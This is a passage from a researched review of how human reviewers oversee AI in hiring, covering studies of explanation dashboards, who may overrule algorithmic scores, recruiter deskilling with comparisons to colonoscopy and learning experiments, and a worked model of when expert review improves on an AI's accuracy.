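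Many of the 328 students in that experiment complained that 60 seconds per résumé was too short, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 143 others and no time limit. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was 62%, compared with 61% before. The second group was small, and the researchers didn't randomly assign people to have more time, but the result suggests that more time alone won't help reviewers catch more errors.

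A simpler explanation showed a bar for each criterion, green if the applicant fully met it and red otherwise. A reviewer could then spot a contradiction, such as a row of green bars beside the verdict "unsuitable". The bars didn't make the 320 students in this experiment significantly more accurate either, but when the advice was wrong, they made the students more confident in their decisions by about a third of a point out of seven. Cecil and colleagues suggest that the students felt surer because they found errors more easily, but if so, one would expect them to have corrected more errors.

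### Explanations that HR managers liked and misread

An explanation might fail because the reviewer doesn't understand it. In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) tested this with 410 HR managers in Germany. They recreated part of a real recruiting dashboard from its vendor's advertising. The top-ranked applicant had an A grade but a much lower skill match than the applicants ranked below, and nothing on the screen explained why.

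Everyone first assessed this plain dashboard. Each manager then saw a second version with one of three explanations, assigned at random.

- "Important features" listed the information that had influenced the result, without showing how much each item counted. For Joan, one item might be recent experience.
- "What if?" described what would have to change for the result to be different. Joan might rank in the top 15 if she had another year of recent experience.
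- "Ranking criteria" set out the general rules that the model applied to everyone.

The managers rated how trustworthy, transparent, comprehensible and useful each dashboard was, and whether they could act on it. All three explanations raised the average rating by 0.2 to 0.3 points. The improvement was statistically significant among managers with medium or high AI literacy, but not among those with low literacy.

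Kalff and Simbeck also asked five factual questions about each dashboard, such as whether the person in second place had more suitable skills. The possible answers were "yes", "no" and "you can't tell", so someone guessing at random would get 1.67 right on average. The table shows the average number of correct answers before and after the researchers added each explanation. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

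| Explanation | Low AI literacy | Medium AI literacy | High AI literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| What if? | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

The managers understood the plain dashboard poorly. One group averaged 2.93 out of five, and the others got barely half the answers right at best. Adding ranking criteria lowered scores at every level of literacy, although managers with medium or high literacy liked the dashboard better with them. An employer who asked staff whether the criteria helped would therefore get a misleadingly positive answer.

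Only managers with high AI literacy who saw the important features improved significantly, from 1.98 to 3.35. But their starting score was unusually low compared with the other two high-literacy groups, which scored 2.29 and 2.48 after seeing the same plain dashboard. If the first group had started at about that level, it would have gained roughly one point instead of 1.4. That would still be the largest improvement in the study, so this kind of explanation may help some people, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

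Managers in the study also rated their own AI literacy, including how well they could explain how AI applications make decisions. In all three groups, those who rated themselves highest got fewer answers right on the plain dashboard than those who rated themselves lowest. Kalff and Simbeck interpret this as overconfidence. A reviewer can therefore be unable to interpret an AI's output and not know it, which is a reason to check what people have learned from a literacy course instead of asking them.

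The falls in scores may be partly due to tiredness or boredom in the second round. The researchers can't separate these from the effect of an explanation, because nobody saw the plain dashboard twice. Tiredness can't account for all of the falls, since scores fell much more consistently with ranking criteria than with important features. The results for managers with low literacy are the least certain, because there were only 91 of them across the three groups and their two significant falls had p-values of about 0.03.

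An explanation might also tempt people to answer a question without enough information from the dashboard. If the recruiter reads that the software gives weight to recent experience, he may think he knows why Joan is in 31st place, even though the general rule doesn't show how many points she lost under it. Kalff and Simbeck didn't test this. They also didn't ask anyone to accept or reject an applicant, so their experiment measures misunderstanding rather than deference.

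### Who may overrule the score

A reviewer who understands both the job and the score still needs other people to accept their objection to the score. *Hiring Algorithms* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2019) shows how staff at a large consumer goods company, called MultiCo in the paper, argued over this. The researchers spent 726 hours there between October 2018 and April 2019, watching 110 meetings and 27 selection events.

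More than 10,000 people a year applied for 100 trainee posts at MultiCo. Applicants played online games designed to measure mental and social traits, and an algorithm calculated how closely each person matched the company's top performers. HR wanted a human involved at every step so that the company could correct mistakes. HR staff did make each decision at their weekly meetings, but they rejected applicants using a fixed cut-off that the data specialists had calculated, which left them very little to decide.

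HR staff soon began to make exceptions. They could demand a match of at least 85% for a popular programme in Germany, but not for a British programme with fewer applicants. They also sometimes let through a person who had narrowly missed the cut-off. The HR manager worried that these exceptions were unfair. Although HR had the power to depart from the algorithm, the manager asked the data specialists to reduce the need for it by setting better cut-offs that would stay the same for the whole recruitment cycle.

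Managers elsewhere in the company had less power. One sales manager wanted to hire his intern, whose work he had seen, but the intern had scored 30%. The manager was furious and argued that human assessment should count for more, while HR defended the need to treat applicants consistently. The manager was confident and had evidence that wasn't available to the algorithm, so more training in payroll or AI would have made no difference to someone in his position. He may still have been wrong, because managers can overrate people they know, and an exception for one intern may be unfair to applicants who never had an internship.

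The argument peaked in spring 2019, when the data specialists' results showed that some applicants with match scores of 92% had received no offers because human assessors had rejected them. The HR manager asked whether the AI assessment worked. The data specialists' manager replied, "You mean, does the human assessment work?" The mismatch alone couldn't show which assessment was right, because the rejected applicants never did the job. In a dispute like this, much depends on whose judgement the company treats as the standard and who has to prove the other wrong.

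HR's doubts about the algorithm had grown partly because some recruiters happened not to apply it to everyone at first. One of the few applicants who got through without it received an offer from the Spanish sales programme, although the algorithm would have rejected him. If every recruiter had obeyed the cut-off, HR would not have seen that human assessors could think highly of someone the algorithm ranked low.

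Authority can also shift while a company is building a system. For *When the Machine Meets the Expert*, the same three researchers spent two years studying developers building a hiring system for a large international organisation. The developers at first wanted to keep hiring experts out of the process. After both sides reflected on how they reached their conclusions, the developers combined machine learning with the experts' knowledge. Recruiters who help to build a tool in this way may find it easier to question later, though the study mainly examined how the system was developed, not how often recruiters caught its errors.

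A clearer explanation of the algorithm doesn't necessarily give the reviewer more power. *Ethical Considerations in Algorithm Construction* (Coron and Porcher, 2026) examines a French telecommunications company that was developing one algorithm to screen CVs and another to recommend training courses to staff. HR managers wanted the algorithms to be transparent so that users could evaluate and challenge the results, but data scientists used transparency to shift responsibility onto users when a recommendation was flawed. The fieldwork dates from 2016 and 2017, but the same conflict could arise with any tool that displays reasons for its recommendations. A recruiter who has seen the explanation may get the blame for a bad decision without having had the time or permission to make a different one.

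### HR professionals who distrust algorithms

Many HR professionals are wary of AI, which seems to conflict with the idea that they defer to it. Tandon, Dhir and colleagues collected written answers from 58 HR professionals in Britain and the United States for *Exploring the Duality of Perceptions* (2024). Most were managers, and their work included recruitment, pay and performance management. They were uncertain about algorithms and worried about the effects on their organisations, but many also saw benefits. Tandon and colleagues describe them as cautiously fearful and think "aversion" may be too strong a word. Some coped with their fears by avoiding the technology, while others embraced it or tried to work alongside it.

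The researchers asked specifically about fear and aversion, which probably brought out more of both. They also collected opinions, not decisions about applicants, and the two can differ. The French recruiters, for example, trusted HR Predict less than a human adviser but followed it more.

In interviews by Li and colleagues, one technical recruiter said she used LinkedIn and ZipRecruiter every day but ran her own keyword searches to avoid the AI's suggestions. She had often hired people who met only 75% or 80% of the requirements on paper and then did well, and she feared the software would leave such people out. She also said it had recommended someone as a top match for a job in Python, a programming language, though that person's work had never been mainly in Python. Her objection was about the job, so she needed domain expertise to make it.

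Another experienced recruiter had stopped using such software because he could do the same work himself with a little more time. A recruiter with six months' experience was delighted that it suggested search terms for her. This fits the idea that people rely on AI more when they are less sure of their own skill. But the evidence comes from a handful of people, and nobody checked whether the confident recruiters' own searches found better applicants.

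Even the technical recruiter couldn't avoid the AI entirely. Her broad searches produced vague results, so she had to read further down the list, and she had noticed that websites were removing the manual search options she depended on. A software change can stop a reviewer from acting on a doubt even if nobody at the employer intended it to.

Reviewers can also resist AI for reasons that have little to do with its errors. At one company, recruiters strongly opposed an AI chatbot for screening applicants. The head of recruitment thought they didn't understand how it worked and probably felt threatened because it asked the same questions they did. Such opposition could lead reviewers to reject good and bad recommendations alike. A recruiter who ignores every score never defers to the AI, but she corrects its mistakes only when she judges the résumés correctly herself.

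## How relying on AI erodes recruiting skill

Recruiters need to judge applicants well themselves to correct an AI's mistakes, and relying on the AI may make them worse at it. Some recruiters say this has happened to them or their colleagues. Nobody appears to have measured it in recruiters, though, and results from other occupations are mixed on whether people lose skill and how much.

### From less practice to weaker checking

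Suppose the recruiter handling Joan Pryce's application fills 20 vacancies a year, with about 140 applicants each. Without AI, he would read 2,800 applications. If he opens only the 15 that the software ranks highest for each vacancy, he reads 300. Those 300 are likely to be easier to judge, because people at the top of the list mostly fit the job description closely. He gets little practice with applicants like Joan, whose long payroll record he would have to weigh against a recent career break.

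He also learns less from his mistakes. When he chose whom to phone, he could trace a disappointing call, or a complaint from the head of finance, to something he had misread in a résumé. Now the software mostly chooses for him, so he learns little from a disappointing call about how well he reads résumés.

After a year or two of relying on AI rankings, a recruiter may be slower and less accurate with an unranked pile of applications. He then has no firm opinion of his own to compare with the AI's ranking, so he notices fewer of its mistakes. He also finds it harder to work without the AI, which gives him another reason to rely on it. *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on clinical expertise, reviews similar accounts of doctors losing chances to practise, be corrected and consolidate what they have learned when they delegate tasks to a machine.

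Good results with AI can hide the problem. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) draws on psychologists' distinction between performance, or how well people do a task while practising it, and learning, or what they can still do later. Practice that feels hard, because people have to remember things and correct their own errors, often produces more lasting learning than practice that goes smoothly. A recruiter may therefore produce better shortlists as soon as he starts using AI, yet learn nothing from making them.

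None of these steps is inevitable. The recruiter might use the time he saves to interview applicants and become a better interviewer. If the AI only takes notes, he still has to judge the applicant.

An experienced recruiter can lose a skill through lack of use, while a newcomer who has only ever worked from ranked lists may never acquire it, a problem some medical writers call never-skilling. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* also describes mis-skilling, in which people learn the AI's errors. For example, a newcomer who always sees applicants with career breaks ranked near the bottom may come to believe that they belong there.

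A recruiter can also lose the habit of deciding when to use AI, even if he can still judge a résumé himself. He gives AI each new task because that is quicker, without considering whether it does the task well.

### What 22 recruiters described

Surati and colleagues spoke to each recruiter for about an hour and asked them to reconstruct their most recent hire. The participants ranged from a specialist with one year's experience to a director with 27.

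Most of the recruiters felt firmly in control of hiring decisions, and one called herself the deciding factor. But another said she didn't need to double-check whom her AI filter had screened out, because she trusted it. A third could "almost blindly" forward the 15% of applicants that an AI agent had approved. She still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and the bot only did what she told it to. But she couldn't know from being responsible whether the bot had chosen the right 15%.

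Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" of hiring because it shapes the criteria and evidence before anyone makes what they would call a decision. The director with 27 years' experience said his team didn't use AI to make real decisions, but the team had Gemini draft its rubrics, and he said the drafts didn't need much work. The AI summaries that hiring managers read instead of transcripts have a similar influence.

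The director also described a case in which his staff used an AI-written rubric without reviewing it. The seventh item, partway down the list, didn't belong there, but nobody noticed until staff asked him whether they should have asked candidates about it. By then it had led to inappropriate rankings.

Surati and colleagues see this as negligence to the point of deskilling. They may be right, but other explanations are possible. The staff may have lacked skill, either because they had forgotten how to write a rubric or because they had never learned. Or they may have been able to spot item seven but not read that far.

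There is more direct evidence that recruiters are losing the habit of deciding when to use AI. Some participants had clear limits. One didn't trust AI to screen applicants at all, and another didn't want it used in interviews. But a recruiter with a year's experience couldn't think of any task she shouldn't give it, though she was sure there was one. Another said ChatGPT sometimes failed to write a usable candidate search, and that she often just tried it again later.

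Employers had encouraged the use of AI. One participant's company was setting greater use of AI as a goal for every department for the following year. A recruiter in that position might know which tasks she should keep doing herself but still feel unable to do so.

Some participants had become reluctant to do the work by hand. A chief executive said of reading résumés, "I'm not going to read that," and compared it to reading a book. Her remark shows she disliked the task, but she might still have done it well if she had to.

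### The retreat to gut feeling

Many participants also relied more on instinct, partly because applicants use AI too. They believed applicants were pasting job descriptions into a chatbot and asking it to rewrite their résumés to match. A perfect match, which recruiters used to hope for, now made them suspicious. One participant also treated bold type as a warning sign.

Because recruiters no longer trusted the documents, many fell back on "vibe checks" and their sense of who would fit the company's culture. Several thought judging culture fit was the part of the job AI couldn't do, which may have made it more attractive to people worried about being replaced. Surati and colleagues warn that judging culture fit can bring back the personal bias that some of these recruiters hoped AI would remove.

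Relying on instinct could also speed up the loss of skill. A recruiter who rejects Joan because her résumé looks too polished practises guessing who used a chatbot and learns nothing about payroll. The interviews don't show how often such guesses were right.

### New skills, and a junior's worry

AI also taught some recruiters things they wanted to know. One had ChatGPT write complicated Excel formulas and explain why they failed, and she learned to do a common type of lookup herself. Another pasted in job descriptions and asked it to explain the technology in plain language, which helped her talk to candidates who might hang up if she mispronounced its name.

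The second of these recruiters was unsure about the trade-off. She thought she would know much more if someone had trained her in the technology. When she used AI-written screening questions, she felt she was "just reading from a prompter". She had learned enough to hold a conversation, but she may not have been able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

The recruiter with a year's experience was trying to depend less on ChatGPT so that she could still do her job if she ever lost access to it. Surati and colleagues conclude that deskilling was particularly severe among junior recruiters, but few of their participants were clearly junior. Of the 16 who gave their length of experience, only two had less than four years. The recruiter's remark about ChatGPT also expresses a worry about the future, which she was already addressing.

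Another limitation is how Surati and colleagues chose and questioned their participants. They messaged 560 people on LinkedIn and interviewed 19 of them, plus three found through acquaintances and referrals. They chose people who already used generative AI, so they had no comparison with recruiters who didn't. They also worded one question to make deskilling easier to admit, which probably produced franker answers but may also have prompted people to look for examples.

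### No measured loss among recruiters

No published study appears to have tested recruiters' unaided judgement before and after they began using AI, or compared it with that of similar recruiters who did not use AI. The claim that AI erodes recruiting skill therefore rests on reasoning about how that would happen, on interviews and on evidence from other kinds of work.

Opinion surveys can't show whether relying on AI erodes recruiting skill. Cooper (2026) reports in *HR Can Lead the Charge Against AI-Fueled Competency Decline* that 57% of American workers in an April 2026 SHRM survey were at least moderately concerned about the effects of overusing AI. The survey covered workers in general and measured their concern rather than their skill.

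In the closest experiment, by Wu and colleagues, people used AI for writing tasks such as drafting a performance review (cited in Shen and Tamkin, 2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*). The AI improved their work, but the improvement disappeared when they did later tasks alone. They failed to gain a skill, which isn't the same as losing one they already had.

### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

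The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious growths on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off.

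The researchers compared 1,443 examinations done without AI, some in the three months or so before AI was introduced and the rest in the three months after. The 19 doctors who did them had an average of almost 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced and 22.4% after. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

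*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. The table shows both studies, but they counted different things, so only figures within the same row are comparable.

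| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, while using it on other days | After AI was withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | – |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

The AI helped inexperienced Norwegian doctors while they had it. Once it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point after adjustment for patients and other factors. This doesn't rule out a modest loss of skill, because some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase. The first and last phases were also 17 months apart on average, and the inexperienced doctors might have improved over that time anyway, which could have hidden some loss.

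The Polish result has weaknesses of its own. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. The researchers also had no record of how long doctors spent looking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which summarises the published objections, adds that the average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

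Another reason for doubt is that even with the AI on, the Polish doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations (see the table), fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. That difference isn't statistically significant after adjustment, but if lost skill were the whole explanation, a useful AI would probably have made up for it. Perhaps the patients had changed, or the doctors looked less carefully both with and without the AI.

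Both studies could still be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days during the period when they were measured, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The Polish doctors may have got used to a marker on the screen and become less watchful on days without one, a problem that might disappear if they stopped using AI altogether. A recruiter who works mostly from ranked lists and occasionally gets an unranked pile is more like the Polish doctors.

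Other evidence from colonoscopy is more reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on their own than those who had trained conventionally, but the study included only six doctors.

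### Learning something new with AI

Experiments on learning are a better guide to what might happen to newcomers. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a code library they had not used before. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, those who had the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. The group with the assistant didn't complete the tasks significantly faster.

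The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Recruiters need a similar skill to check an AI's ranking, and this result suggests that letting AI do the work is a poor way to learn it.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and sorted the participants who had AI into six patterns of use. In three of these, people asked for explanations or worked to understand the code in other ways, and their average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, the averages ranged from 24% to 39%. Each group had only a few people, and they chose their own way of working, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or able programmers.

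The effect on learning extends beyond junior staff. More than half of these programmers had at least seven years' coding experience, but the library was new to them. In the same way, a recruiter who has hired payroll staff for twenty years is a novice when first filling a cybersecurity job.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect in a larger experiment. Some of the 585 participants solved fraction problems with AI and the rest without it, and then everyone did three more alone. Those who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the others. The gap was much wider in an earlier version, 57% compared with 74%, but the researchers had probably excluded more weak participants from the group without AI.

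The losses were mostly among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped more of them. People who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as those without AI. The groups had scored similarly on an initial test, but again people had chosen for themselves how to use the AI.

People probably got used to easy answers and tried less hard, especially as their pay didn't depend on being right. The session took about 15 minutes, which is too short to forget how to subtract fractions. If they did try less hard, the experiment shows how quickly effort can fall, but it can't show how much skill someone loses over years.

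AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The advantage lasted for students who had used the AI as a tutor but faded for those who had let it write for them.

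Fan describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues that compared two versions of an AI chatbot among about a thousand school pupils. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems but then 17% worse than other pupils on an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions improved practice results even more and caused no detectable harm in the exam. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so this is better evidence than the comparisons between people who chose how to use AI.

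Some effects of relying on AI may take years to appear. A working paper by Stromberg, Lei and Wu followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months, according to PPC Land. After pupils began using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and their closed-book exam scores fell by 20%. The Decoder reports that the full effect on entrance exams took about two years to emerge. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, and pupils self-reported when they had started using AI.

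### The first rung of the job

Recruiters often start out by reading applications, a task that AI readily takes over. Fan cites economists who argue that automating entry-level tasks removes the way junior staff pick up tacit skill, and other research that found companies adopting AI hire fewer juniors. In recruiting, this would mean that fewer people learn to read résumés and that those who do get less practice.

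A manager may not notice that a junior recruiter is learning little, because the AI makes the work look competent. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), a study of the records of 10,419 competitive programmers, points out that two programmers can produce the same work with AI even if one used it to support practice and the other to avoid it. Two junior recruiters could likewise hand in equally good shortlists when only one could defend the ranking.

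The junior may not notice either. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had played a game with AI help did not reliably do better than others when they later played alone, but they rated their success in those unaided rounds significantly higher. Similarly, the HR managers who rated their own AI literacy highest got more questions about a dashboard wrong.

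### What carries over to hiring

Hiring differs from these tasks in how people find out whether they were right. A laboratory can examine a growth, code either runs or fails, and a fraction problem has one answer. An employer may need a year to learn whether a new payroll manager is any good, and never learns whether a rejected candidate would have been better. The six-percentage-point drop among Polish endoscopists is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much skill recruiters would lose.

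Because feedback is slow, it is also unclear how much skill recruiters build through ordinary practice. The HR professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment did no better than chance without AI, and more than a third of the French recruiters who received no advice preferred the weaker applicant. Some of the skill recruiters lose may not have been worth keeping, depending on when expert reviewers improve on the AI.

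The findings probably apply best to recruiting questions with checkable answers, such as what a payroll manager does at the end of the tax year, whether a certificate meets a requirement, or whether a summary matches the transcript. People learn the answers by looking them up, getting them wrong and hearing about it from a hiring manager. If AI supplies the answer each time, a newcomer may never learn them, much like the programmers who let the assistant write their code.

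Applying the argument to appraisal and promotion is a further extrapolation. A manager who has AI draft performance reviews may get less practice at weighing evidence about staff and explaining ratings to them. But she still works with those staff, so she keeps a source of feedback that a recruiter loses when he stops opening candidates' files.

Slow feedback makes a decline harder to see in all of these cases. The Polish centres recorded how often each doctor found an adenoma, so researchers could spot a change within months. Few recruiters have an equivalent figure. An employer that didn't record recruiters' unaided judgements before introducing AI has nothing to compare their current ones with.

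## When an expert reviewer improves on the AI

An expert reviewer improves on the AI only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce. This gets harder as the AI gets better, because there are fewer mistakes to correct and more good recommendations to wrongly overrule. In most research on selecting people, experts who overruled a good test or formula made worse decisions on average. Expertise still helps with work that a score doesn't cover, such as choosing the criteria or finding facts that aren't in the résumé.

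### The condition for review to help

Let e be the AI's error rate, d the reviewer's catch rate and f his false override rate. Out of all recommendations, he turns a share e × d from wrong to right and a share (1 − e) × f from right to wrong. Accuracy after review is therefore:

(1 − e) + e × d − (1 − e) × f

Review raises accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more AI errors than they introduce by changing correct recommendations. This happens when e × d is greater than (1 − e) × f, where e is the AI's error rate, d is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of its correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly changes.

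Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations about whom to interview, and 10% of them are wrong. The table shows how two invented reviewers would change the result.

| | Catch rate 35%, false override rate 10% | Catch rate 60%, false override rate 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations corrected, out of 100 | 35 | 60 |
| Correct recommendations spoiled, out of 900 | 90 | 27 |
| Correct decisions after review | 845 | 933 |
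| Accuracy (AI alone: 90%) | 84.5% | 93.3% |

With the reviewer in the first column, the employer ends up with 55 more wrong decisions than it would with no review. He might still look conscientious, because he catches more than a third of the errors and leaves nine out of ten correct recommendations alone.

To meet this condition, the catch rate must be more than (1 − e) ÷ e times the false override rate. This multiple rises steeply as the AI improves.

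| AI accuracy | Catch rate must exceed the false override rate by a factor of | Highest false override rate a reviewer with a 60% catch rate can afford |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 20% |
| 80% | 4 | 15% |
| 90% | 9 | 6.7% |
| 95% | 19 | 3.2% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.6% |

A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly changes 5% of correct recommendations improves the results of an AI that is right 90% of the time, but worsens those of an AI that is right 95% of the time. An employer that upgrades its software could therefore make a useful reviewer harmful, even if the reviewer's skill stays the same.

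Greater suspicion, like greater confidence, is likely to make reviewers override more correct recommendations as well as more wrong ones, so they have to get better at telling the two apart. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, similarly treat oversight as a problem of detecting inaccurate or unfair outputs among acceptable ones.

The calculation assumes that each case has a knowable right answer. An employer can check whether an applicant holds a required certificate, but there may be no knowable right answer to whether she would be the best payroll manager. The employer therefore has to estimate both rates from test cases with known answers.

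It also assumes that all errors are equally serious. If correcting a mistake matters three times as much as avoiding a false override, the 35 corrections in the first column count as 105 and outweigh the 90 spoiled decisions. That could be true where the AI's typical mistake is to reject a good applicant for a job that few people can do, and the reviewer's typical mistake is to grant an unnecessary interview. Any benefit from the review also has to be weighed against the reviewer's time.

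### Why a better AI might lead to worse decisions

The condition assumes a fixed catch rate, but reviewers may check less carefully when they know the AI is good. Dell'Acqua modeled this mathematically in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) and then tested it on recruiters.

In the model, each candidate is either good or bad, and the AI gives the recruiter a score, s, between 0 and 1. Good candidates tend to get high scores and bad ones low scores. A number called a measures how precise the AI is. At a = 1 the scores are pure noise, and as a rises they separate good candidates from bad ones more cleanly. If half of all candidates are good, the probability that a candidate with score s is good is:

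s^(a−1) ÷ (s^(a−1) + (1 − s)^(a−1))

The recruiter can follow the score, or he can investigate and find out the truth. If a correct decision is worth 1 to him and the effort of investigating subtracts 0.2, he investigates only when the score leaves him less than 80% sure of either answer.

An AI with a = 1.5 would be right about 65% of the time on its own, and a recruiter using it investigates scores between about 0.06 and 0.94. With a = 2, the AI would be right 75% of the time on its own, and he investigates only scores between 0.2 and 0.8.

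| | Weaker AI | Better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 65% | 75% |
| Share of candidates the recruiter investigates | 90% | 60% |
| Error rate among the rest | 14% | 10% |
| Accuracy of recruiter and AI together | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The better AI makes fewer mistakes per unchecked candidate, but the recruiter leaves four times as many candidates unchecked, so more mistakes get through. Combined accuracy is lowest, at about 95.6%, when the AI alone is right roughly 80% of the time, and rises again as the AI approaches perfect accuracy.

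These figures assume that a recruiter who investigates a candidate always reaches the right answer. Under that assumption, even a useless AI leads to perfect decisions, because the recruiter investigates everybody. Dell'Acqua chose the assumption to keep the mathematics simple and expects the tension between AI quality and effort to remain in a more realistic version. But the assumption can change the result. If the recruiter investigates the same candidates as before but is right about only 72% of them, roughly the accuracy of real recruiters in the experiment, combined accuracy rises from about 74% with the weaker AI to 79% with the better one. Encouraging people to check more helps only if their checking is more accurate than the recommendations it replaces.

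### The experiment with 181 recruiters

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters, each with at least a year's experience, through an online platform for freelancers. He paid them their usual rates, which averaged about $40 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

Each recruiter assessed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview. They were told to consider only mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so he knew which decisions were correct, as researchers who study hiring rarely do.

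He randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. Those with an AI knew roughly how accurate it was. Everyone first assessed four applications alone, and those with an AI then had eight more to get used to it. All the recruiters learned after each of these 12 applications whether they had been right. The results cover the last 32 applications, on which recruiters got no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

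The recruiters also rated their confidence in each decision. Dell'Acqua combined the decision and confidence into a score from 1 to 10, so a confident mistake counted as worse than a hesitant one. The table shows his estimated effects added to the average for recruiters without AI.

| AI | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Score with confidence (1–10) | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
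| None | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 19 |
| Perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 19 |

The recruiters with the 75% AI clearly took longer over each application than those with the 85% AI, although they didn't click on significantly more of the information. It is less certain that they made better decisions. The one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52), and the gap on the score that includes confidence is at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a later summary from the business school where Dell'Acqua works, calls the results "clear and striking". That is fair for the time spent but too strong for accuracy. The summary also sensibly warns employers not to respond by buying worse AI.

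Experience affected the results in opposite directions. About 72% of the recruiters agreed that they had considerable HR experience. The table shows how many percentage points each AI added to the share of correct decisions, compared with similar recruiters who had no AI.

| AI | Less experienced recruiters | More experienced recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| 75% accurate | +0.4 | +3.1 |
| 85% accurate | +2.5 | +1.0 |
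| Perfect | +16.8 | +10.9 |

Experienced recruiters gained more from the weaker AI and less from the stronger ones. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that experts are more willing to depart from an AI's advice and more likely to add something useful when they do. This helps when the AI is weak, but every departure from a perfect AI's advice is a mistake.

The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Recruiters rated their own experience, and Dell'Acqua reports no test of whether the differences between the two groups could be due to chance. The experienced recruiters also started out more accurate, at 73.2% against 69.9%. They gained less from the 85%-accurate AI but still ended up slightly more accurate than the others. The strongest support for expert review came with the 75%-accurate AI, where experienced recruiters reached about 76%, one point better than the AI alone.

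### Would the employer do better without the recruiters?

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, argues from the same results that recruiters should be taken out of simple prediction tasks. They scored 72.3% alone and 74.4% with the stronger AI. An employer that followed every recommendation from that AI would have scored 85%, so on this view the recruiters relied on it too little.

Based on the published averages, the recruiters rejected roughly 26 of every 100 recommendations from the 85%-accurate AI, about 8 of them rightly and 18 wrongly. With the 75%-accurate AI, they rejected about 47, and about half of those rejections were right. That would mean they caught almost all of the weaker AI's mistakes, which is hard to believe of people who were right 72% of the time alone, so these counts are approximate at best. They still show that working harder brought the recruiters little benefit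 because they changed many more recommendations without getting much better at choosing which ones to change.

Collins also doubts that a repeat of the experiment would show the same difference between the two AIs. Recruiters read that the stronger AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". They may have responded to these words rather than to the accuracy figures. If so, an employer might keep people alert by describing a good AI more modestly. Collins is more confident in the finding about time and effort.

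Collins is right about this task. But Dell'Acqua could put the AI's accuracy at 85% because every applicant had taken a test. An employer usually has only a vendor's claim, or a figure measured on different jobs and applicants. The recruiters also had little chance to contribute anything new. They couldn't phone an applicant or set a mathematics problem, and had to guess one ability from a few biographical facts.

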